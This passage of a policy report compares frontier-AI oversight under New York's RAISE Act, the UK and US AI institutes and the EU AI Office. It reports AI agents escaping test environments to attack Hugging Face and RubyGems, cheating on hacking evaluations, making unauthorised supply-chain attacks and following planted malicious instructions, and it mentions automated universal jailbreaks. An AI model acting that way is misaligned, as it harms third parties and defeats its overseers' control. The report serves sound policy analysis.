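| Fails to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in it | The office | $1,000 a day |
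| Fails to pay its share of the office's costs | The office | The amount owed |
| Fails to publish or send a required safety document | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Fails to report a critical safety incident | Attorney general | Same |
| Makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own safety framework | Attorney general | Same |
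| Breaks its own safety framework | Attorney general | Same |

A developer that refused to register for a year would owe the office $365,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The attorney general might also sue, since the disclosure statement is arguably one of the documents the act requires.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the act's penalties don't apply to developers with revenue below $500 million. If a small company trained a very capable model and concealed an incident, the attorney general would have to find another state law to use against it.

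A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty even if nobody is hurt, so the attorney general could act on some containment failures where the FTC could not show consumer injury. However, each large developer writes its own framework. The act lists the topics that the framework must cover, such as how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but it does not set a level of safety. It would therefore be harder to show that a company had broken its framework if the framework committed it to little.

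### Staff and rules so far

The office is now part of a larger body called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul proposed DIGIT at the start of 2026 as a central authority for digital safety, according to the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026). The office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, arrived in September as deputy director. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His experience is useful for running a register and drafting rules, but the office will also need people who can judge the quality of a developer's risk assessment.

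DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that James had chosen Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's economic justice division, to lead the unit and was still hiring. Six weeks before the act took effect, New York was therefore building two teams, with DIGIT to read the reports and the attorney general's unit to act on them.

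Some technical help may come from a third place, a state research centre at Binghamton University that Hochul announced in November. It will bring together more than 80 scientists, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026) reports that the centre will independently test frontier systems and train AI safety experts. Its researchers will also study whether AI systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre could test models that are already public, but the RAISE Act does not oblige developers to show it anything before release.

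The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but it does not appear to have published any drafts by early December. The department's work on another recent law suggests that rules could take a while. New York passed a law on "buy now, pay later" loans in May 2025. The department asked for information that July, posted a draft in February 2026 and formally proposed rules in July 2026, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026). A 60-day comment period follows a formal proposal, according to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations* (2026). At the same pace, counting from March 2026, the first formal proposal under the RAISE Act would come in about May 2027. The office may also feel less urgency because the RAISE Act, unlike the loan law, can take effect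 without rules.

The wording of the rulemaking power limits what those rules could contain. Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported. The office could probably require developers to report whether they can shut a model down. An order to build that ability would go well beyond reporting, and a developer would have a strong argument that the act does not authorise it.

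### Why the Department of Financial Services?

State officials have said more about why New York needed the law than about why this department should run it, so the reasons have to be inferred. The department already supervises how banks and insurers protect their computer systems, and its cybersecurity rules give them 72 hours to report certain incidents, the same period as in the RAISE Act. The legislature's original bill would have sent AI incident reports to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Neither has the department's experience of receiving confidential reports from companies, questioning the companies and following up.

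The department also has experience billing an industry for the cost of regulating it, and it has taken on an unfamiliar technology before, introducing the first comprehensive state licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015. It already has an interest in frontier models through the companies it regulates. In September 2026 it warned banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models could require them to update their risk assessments, as Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reported. An office that received a developer's incident report could in principle help the department decide what to tell the banks using that developer's model.

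Another possible advantage of a financial regulator is its connection to those in other states. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a platform that state financial regulators already share to pass confidential AI safety reports between states. This would be useful because each state's law otherwise produces a separate set of confidential documents.

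None of these advantages involves knowing much about AI. Alston & Bird point out that the department's authority now reaches large AI developers with no connection to financial services. Few of its examiners probably expected to oversee such companies. The department was a sensible place to set up a reporting system quickly, but whether it was a good place to judge frontier models depends on whom it hires.

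### Supervision without a capital ratio

Standing access is the part of bank supervision most worth copying. Anthropic reviewed its past tests only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, but an examiner with regular access to test logs could have asked for a review earlier. Examiners who visit several companies can also warn one about problems found at another. Irregular ran tests for both Anthropic and Google, so an examiner who found an open internet connection in one developer's tests could have asked about the other's the same week.

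Charging developers should also work, and New York has avoided the worst feature of the OTS's position. The RAISE Act covers models operating in the state wherever their developer is based, so a company cannot escape the office by changing its charter. Developers may get a limited choice of regulator for incident reporting. The office may accept a federal standard that is at least as strict as New York's, and a developer can then opt to follow it instead. The developer must still copy its reports to the office, and breaking the federal standard counts as breaking New York's law. Those are good protections, although Agarwal and colleagues found that two agencies can apply identical rules very differently.

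The hardest part of bank supervision to reproduce for frontier AI is the capital ratio, which compares the money a bank's owners stand to lose with the riskiness of its assets. Regulators have argued for decades about how to calculate it, but they have an agreed number, and US law requires them to act when it falls too low. No comparable number exists for a frontier model. Test results depend on which tools the testers give the model and how hard they try to elicit dangerous behaviour, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. An examiner who thought a developer was taking too much risk would have no such number to cite, and the developer could reply that its own experts disagreed.

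Even so, the banking cases suggest that an agreed number would help less than one might hope. Washington Mutual officially counted as "well capitalized" until the day it failed. Silicon Valley Bank's main capital ratio was about 12 per cent at the end of 2022, above the 7 per cent it needed, but the rules let it leave out roughly $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. In both cases examiners had recorded the real problems, and the reassuring ratio made it easier to put off acting on them.

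An AI supervisor could tie escalation to events instead. For example, an agent leaving its test environment might automatically lead to an inspection, and a missed repair deadline might turn a private warning into a public one. Examiners would have less room to keep granting extensions, and nobody would have to agree first on how to measure a model's overall safety. New York's office could start by requiring developers to report containment failures that hurt nobody. Its power to add reporting requirements seems broad enough for that, but it would need a new law to send examiners in afterwards.

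## What have national AI institutes achieved without legal powers?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have already examined frontier models more closely than New York's AI office will be able to, although neither can force a developer to provide anything. Developers give them access by agreement, often before releasing a model. An institute's results therefore depend on how much access companies give it and whether anyone with authority acts on its findings.

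### How an institute tests a model

The American institute, CAISI, signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, states in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements cover evaluations before and after release, joint research and testing in classified settings. AISI has similar arrangements and also announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May.

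Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. A filter may be all that stops a public chatbot from answering questions about nerve agents, so testing the public version would not show what someone could learn by stealing the model or getting past the filter. Testers therefore measure what the unprotected model can do, then attack the protected version to see how well its safeguards work.

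The simplest tests are sets of questions. CAISI worked with Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. CAISI chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models got roughly half of them right, and the best scored about 67 per cent. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale has kept the questions private because a model trained on them would give misleading results.

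AISI builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model gets in attacking them, because a list of questions reveals little about what an agent could do over several hours of work. The result depends partly on how much computing power the testers allow, since an agent that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

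The institute then tells the developer privately what it found, ideally early enough for the company to fix any problems before launch. CAISI also shares its work with specialists from other agencies through a task force on national security risks. Publication comes last, if it happens at all, and the two institutes have diverged in how they handle it.

### AISI and CAISI compared

| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
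|---|---|---|
| Home | A directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual funding | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Testing | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models |
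| Published findings in 2026 | About 40 posts from February to October, including tests of named American models | No new model reports of its own since June; a joint assessment with AISI in July and DualChem with Scale in October |

Two sources give different figures for CAISI's funding only because they count different things. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026 by Transformer, an outlet that covers AI policy, put it at about $15 million for the year, including half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years. It put the budget of Britain's AISI at almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counted only CAISI's regular $10 million, which it put at about an eighth of AISI's budget. AISI also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

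If expensive tests are the most informative, a poorer institute may both test fewer models and underestimate what each one can do. Underestimating is the more worrying mistake because it would falsely reassure officials.

The testing figures do not show that CAISI has been busier than AISI. AISI's figure, from techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), is the number of models tested, while CAISI's is the number of evaluations, which can include several of the same model. CAISI's figure is also five months more recent.

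CAISI has to spread its smaller budget over a wide range of work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out its current role, which is to assess Chinese and other foreign models, help industry develop voluntary standards and act as the industry's main contact in government. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last task could conflict with testing. If CAISI found a serious danger in an American model, foreign governments could cite its report to justify the rules it is supposed to resist.

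AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI, but Transformer found that AISI had more influence inside its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its findings can therefore reach people who can act on them. But this access depends heavily on who holds those jobs, and no law requires a minister to respond to an AISI warning.

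### What the tests have found

The clearest practical result is that developers have repaired weaknesses the institutes reported. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because some of its testing is classified and might never appear in a company's public document. OpenAI did report in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the AI model itself could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one working day. No regulator discussed so far has a record of getting a dangerous software fault fixed that fast, and CAISI did it without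 a subpoena or a threat of penalties.

Repairs like these do not make a model secure. In December 2025 the British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that safeguards were improving but every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards on many different requests. The method worked on the best-defended systems.

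AISI has also given the government and the public information that they could not easily have obtained elsewhere. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a marked improvement in multi-step cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. In July AISI estimated that the best openly released models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Governments can use that gap to estimate how long they have to prepare between a few companies having a new hacking capability and anyone being able to download it.

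Some findings concern how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In simulations it published on 28 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had, for example by tampering with code that other people would install. A customer comparing models would want to know this, and OpenAI had a commercial reason not to advertise it.

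The institute's own practice lagged behind its research. In March it released a test of whether agents can break out of isolated environments, and in April it reported that an agent in one of its own test environments had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator. But by August, agents in its hacking tests had acted against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest evaluations while it tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most of its work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain therefore went without its riskiest cyber tests for roughly two months, while developers were releasing several new models.

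CAISI has published less about American models. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In July 2026, a month after the administration stopped CAISI's model reports, AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American models. Both findings are useful to a company choosing between suppliers. But CAISI has tested many American models before release, and the public has seen few of the results.

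### The restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of two companies' models. CAISI had tested at least one of these models, but other officials made the decisions.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. The order ruled out any compulsory federal licence. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. Fable was a limited version of Mythos, which Anthropic considered too useful to hackers for general release.

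On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic disabled the models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The company presumably could not tell at short notice which users were foreign.

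Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the government's security concerns. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The department was using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The law let it act within hours, which neither the FTC nor New York's AI office could have done. But export controls are poorly suited to making a model safer. They restrict access according to whether a user is foreign, though what the user could do with the model matters more. An American criminal could still exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal could, and a hospital in Canada would lose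 access whatever it used the model for.

CAISI sits in the same department. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer nevertheless concluded that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It described a contest among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. By September Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1.

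On 25 June, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers would need government clearance to use the model, and Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* adds that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities.

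Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long-term model", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. The restriction lasted about two weeks. OpenAI scheduled the full launch for 9 July, after technical testing and talks with officials, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

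A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying in a statement reported by Curi that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. That was probably right legally, but OpenAI had just watched the government force its main competitor to withdraw two products, so refusing would have been a large risk. The White House had obtained something close to a licensing decision, even though the order it was acting under forbade compulsory licences.

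The government may still have been right about the models, but outsiders cannot judge because it published neither its evidence nor CAISI's results. If Fable's safeguards were easy to defeat, a quick suspension could have prevented serious attacks. The two-week delay to GPT-5.6 did the public little harm. Transformer's account of CAISI's role relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, so it may underrate advice that CAISI gave in private.

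The episode does show that putting the technical office and the legal power in one department did not ensure that they worked together. No rule required Commerce to consult CAISI before restricting a model, to explain why it disagreed with CAISI's findings, or to tell the developer what to fix. A similar problem could arise in any ministry with both a laboratory and a licensing office.

### How AISI lost early access

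In Britain the problem was access to models. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision raised fears in the UK that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models.

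On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the National Cyber Director's office had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If the policy already applied at the start of the month, it might also explain why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1.

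The administration backed down less than three weeks after the request became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. The minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

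A British law might not have prevented this. If Parliament had required developers to submit models to AISI while the White House was asking them not to, they could not have satisfied both governments, and most would probably have sided with the one that could take their products off the market worldwide. But a law would have made the conflict public, because a developer selling in Britain would have had to explain why it had not complied. Under a voluntary arrangement, Anthropic could lawfully release its model without involving AISI.

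### Is having no power an advantage?

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that companies tell an institute more because it cannot punish them. AISI presents itself this way in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day Narayan announced the restored access. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to help them agree on good practice, which might later inform formal standards.

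The argument is plausible because testing needs more than a copy of the model. The developer's engineers have to prepare special versions, explain which tools the model works best with and help interpret strange results. A hostile developer could fully comply with a legal demand and still leave testers with a model that performed badly for reasons they did not understand. AISI has also stress-tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own AI systems. Companies might be much more reluctant to expose weaknesses in those monitors to a body that could fine them for those weaknesses.

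Aviation offers some evidence that a body without legal powers can encourage people to report mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. They had been wary of reporting to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. The FAA also encourages reports to NASA by generally waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files one within ten days. NASA's lack of power is therefore useful partly because the FAA can penalise pilots. An AI developer that tells AISI about a mistake gains no comparable protection, since there is usually no penalty to waive.

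Bank supervision fits the argument less well, because banks open their files to examiners who can penalise them. The power to penalise discourages people from volunteering information, but that effect matters less when the law requires them to provide it.

The events of 2026 also count against the idea that lacking legal powers secures an institute's access. AISI had gained no new powers when it lost early access in September. Developers gave priority to the US government, which had forced Anthropic's models offline in June, over AISI, which could not punish them. The comparison is imperfect because both companies are American and would probably have favoured Washington anyway. Still, it suggests that developers consider what each government can do to them when deciding whom to satisfy first.

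Relying on goodwill could also make an institute cautious about what it publishes. In August AISI attributed most of the unauthorised actions in its tests to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and about a month later Anthropic released the next version without AISI's involvement. No public evidence connects the two events, and AISI published further critical findings afterwards, including an October analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way. But unlike an examiner with guaranteed access, AISI's managers have to consider whether each damaging report could lead a developer to withhold its next model.

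An institute's influence depends largely on what kind of problem it finds. Developers usually welcome private reports of jailbreaks or security holes, because fixing them is cheap and an attack would be embarrassing. They have far less reason to welcome a finding that they should delay a profitable model for several months while competitors release theirs. Neither AISI nor CAISI has publicly shown that its advice alone persuaded a developer to accept a loss of that size.

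## What changes when a technical office has legal powers?

The European Commission's AI Office employs specialists who can test a frontier model and can legally require a developer to hand one over. AISI and CAISI also have such specialists but depend on developers' consent. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

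### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission created the office in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency, and the commissioners, who are politicians, are ultimately responsible for its decisions. Two of the six units the Commission lists do most of the enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other handles the safety of the most advanced models. The remaining four work on matters such as robotics, innovation and AI in health care.

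Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, over 40 worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. A month later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the team that evaluates frontier models at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people across the two enforcement units. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

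A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities, according to the European Commission. They include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning. The panel gives a small office access to people it could not afford to hire, but they have other jobs and cannot run an investigation for it.

### From a question to a fine

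The act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

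The office would normally begin with a request for information, which can demand technical documents, test results and other material it needs to check compliance. It does not need a court order or any suspicion of a violation, so this power is closer to a bank examiner's than to the FTC's. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

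The office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or after a "qualified alert", the scientific panel's formal warning about systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what a developer may have to provide, including source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did, because the developer could otherwise see the testers' questions and prepare the model to pass those tests without making it safer.

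The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous twelve months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. A ban would make experts hard to find, because few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them have worked for the companies that build them.

The next step is to request corrective measures. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. These resemble an FTC consent order.

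If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it finishes investigating. It needs only initial evidence of a violation, and no judge has to approve the order first. None of the other bodies discussed so far has an emergency power written specifically for AI models.

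Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million, but even that is more than fifteen times New York's maximum for a first violation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 of the act puts those failures under the same 3 per cent maximum. With a lower maximum, hiding a serious violation would have cost a company less than admitting it.

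Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and let it see the evidence. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

### What counts as compliance

The act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not explain how to isolate a test environment or decide whether a risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that gives more detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

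Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Christoph, while Meta is the best-known company that has not. A signatory can demonstrate compliance with the act by following the code. Other companies must demonstrate compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

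The code partly solves the vagueness problem that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD, because the Commission can ask whether a company did the particular things it had agreed to do. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), signatories have promised, for example, to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The code also gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models. New York allows only 72 hours, but its reporting duty covers far fewer such breaches.

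As in New York, each company writes its own safety framework and decides how much risk it will accept. The AI Office is better able to challenge a weak framework, because the act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the framework contains. But the office would have to show that the company's standard was too low, and there is no agreed measure of model safety to compare that standard with.

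### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce them. The requests covered security, independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes earlier supervision as "very cooperative" and thinks the requests show that the office now expects developers to be ready.

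The office then opened a separate inquiry into the hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on cases in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the office was asking the leading developers, among other things, whether they ran models in environments the models could not escape.

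On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), they could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Formally opening a case would start the procedure that can end in a fine. It would not give the office new investigative powers, because the office can already demand information and test models without an open case.

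In a third case, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the act required. This could be an easier case than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the Commission would only have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report and failed to do so, not whether its containment was good enough.

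### Does the act cover models in testing?

All these cases depend on whether the act applied to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models in testing. Under the reading most favourable to the companies, a model is not yet a product if nobody can buy it, even if it causes serious damage.

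The Commission replies that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 of the act supports this reading, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt.

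The two articles are easiest to reconcile if the duty applies only once a model is released but then also covers the developer's earlier work on it. Once a developer sells a model in the EU, the Commission could examine whether it had managed the risks of building and testing that model. If the developer never released the model, the exemption would continue to apply. This reading would cover many important cases, but it would leave out a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal use.

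Part of the OpenAI case may therefore depend on the dates. The Next Web reported that one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which was widely released in July. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, OpenAI could not easily argue that the test came before release. The other model would need a separate analysis.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test once the model was attacking a real company. But the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to collect data about how a system performs. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep their models inside a simulated environment, so the accident fits the definition poorly. A separate exemption covers models built solely for scientific research, according to *EU AI Act Research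 Exemptions Under Scrutiny*. A commercial developer would struggle to use that exemption for a model it meant to sell.

Officials seem to have chosen another argument. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, a company that already sells powerful models must have an adequate process for managing risk, and the violation is its failure to have one rather than the test itself. The argument is sensible as policy, but a court could object that it uses the risk assessment to regulate the same activity that Article 2(8) excludes.

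The act also defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU. That may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches had hit any organisations based there. If all the victims were elsewhere, the companies could argue that the risk was not an EU matter.

Even if the Commission wins this dispute, some of its powers are poorly suited to such cases. Its power to withdraw a model from sale has no effect on one that was never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit suggested requiring measures such as limits on internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. That would address the cause, but the Commission would have to monitor computers that are mostly in the United States.

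### Hiring

The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit the people it needs to use its powers. In autumn 2025 it was advertising salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office can employ only EU citizens, and candidates often took other jobs while waiting months for an offer. At least two of its staff had left for AISI that year.

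Hiring has been slow since then. The office had just over 125 staff at the time and planned to add 35 by the end of 2025, but by June 2026 it had added only about 15. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, nineteen months later, in July 2026.

About 40 more posts should follow in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises posts for specialists in areas such as model evaluation and security, and for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to six years in total, and the posts depend on the EU budget. If nobody left, the two enforcement units would grow to about 110 people. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 people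 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office's workload is growing too. Amendments to the act have made it responsible for AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. It could easily spend much of its new capacity on chatbot labels and deepfakes, which affect more people every day than containment failures do.

### Speed

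Combining technical expertise with legal powers has not yet produced a noticeably faster investigation. The Commission sent its questions about the incidents in October, nearly three months after OpenAI's disclosure. The FTC, which has far fewer technical staff working on AI, sent its demands the same month. The Commission's powers were new, however, and it had first tried to get the information voluntarily.

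It had not given the Commission early warning either. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI's agent escaped, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The law already contained reporting duties, but these help only if companies recognise an incident, accept that the law covers it and expect consequences for staying silent.

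A fine would probably take much longer. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If the AI cases opened in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, the Commission would decide them around the start of 2029. By then both companies would have replaced the models involved several times.

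The Commission could shorten this by accepting binding commitments or ordering interim measures. It has not publicly used either power on a frontier model, or announced that it has demanded access to one for testing. The office has so far acted mainly as a legal investigator, and the advantage of having its own testers will not be visible until it uses them.

### Trade and industrial policy

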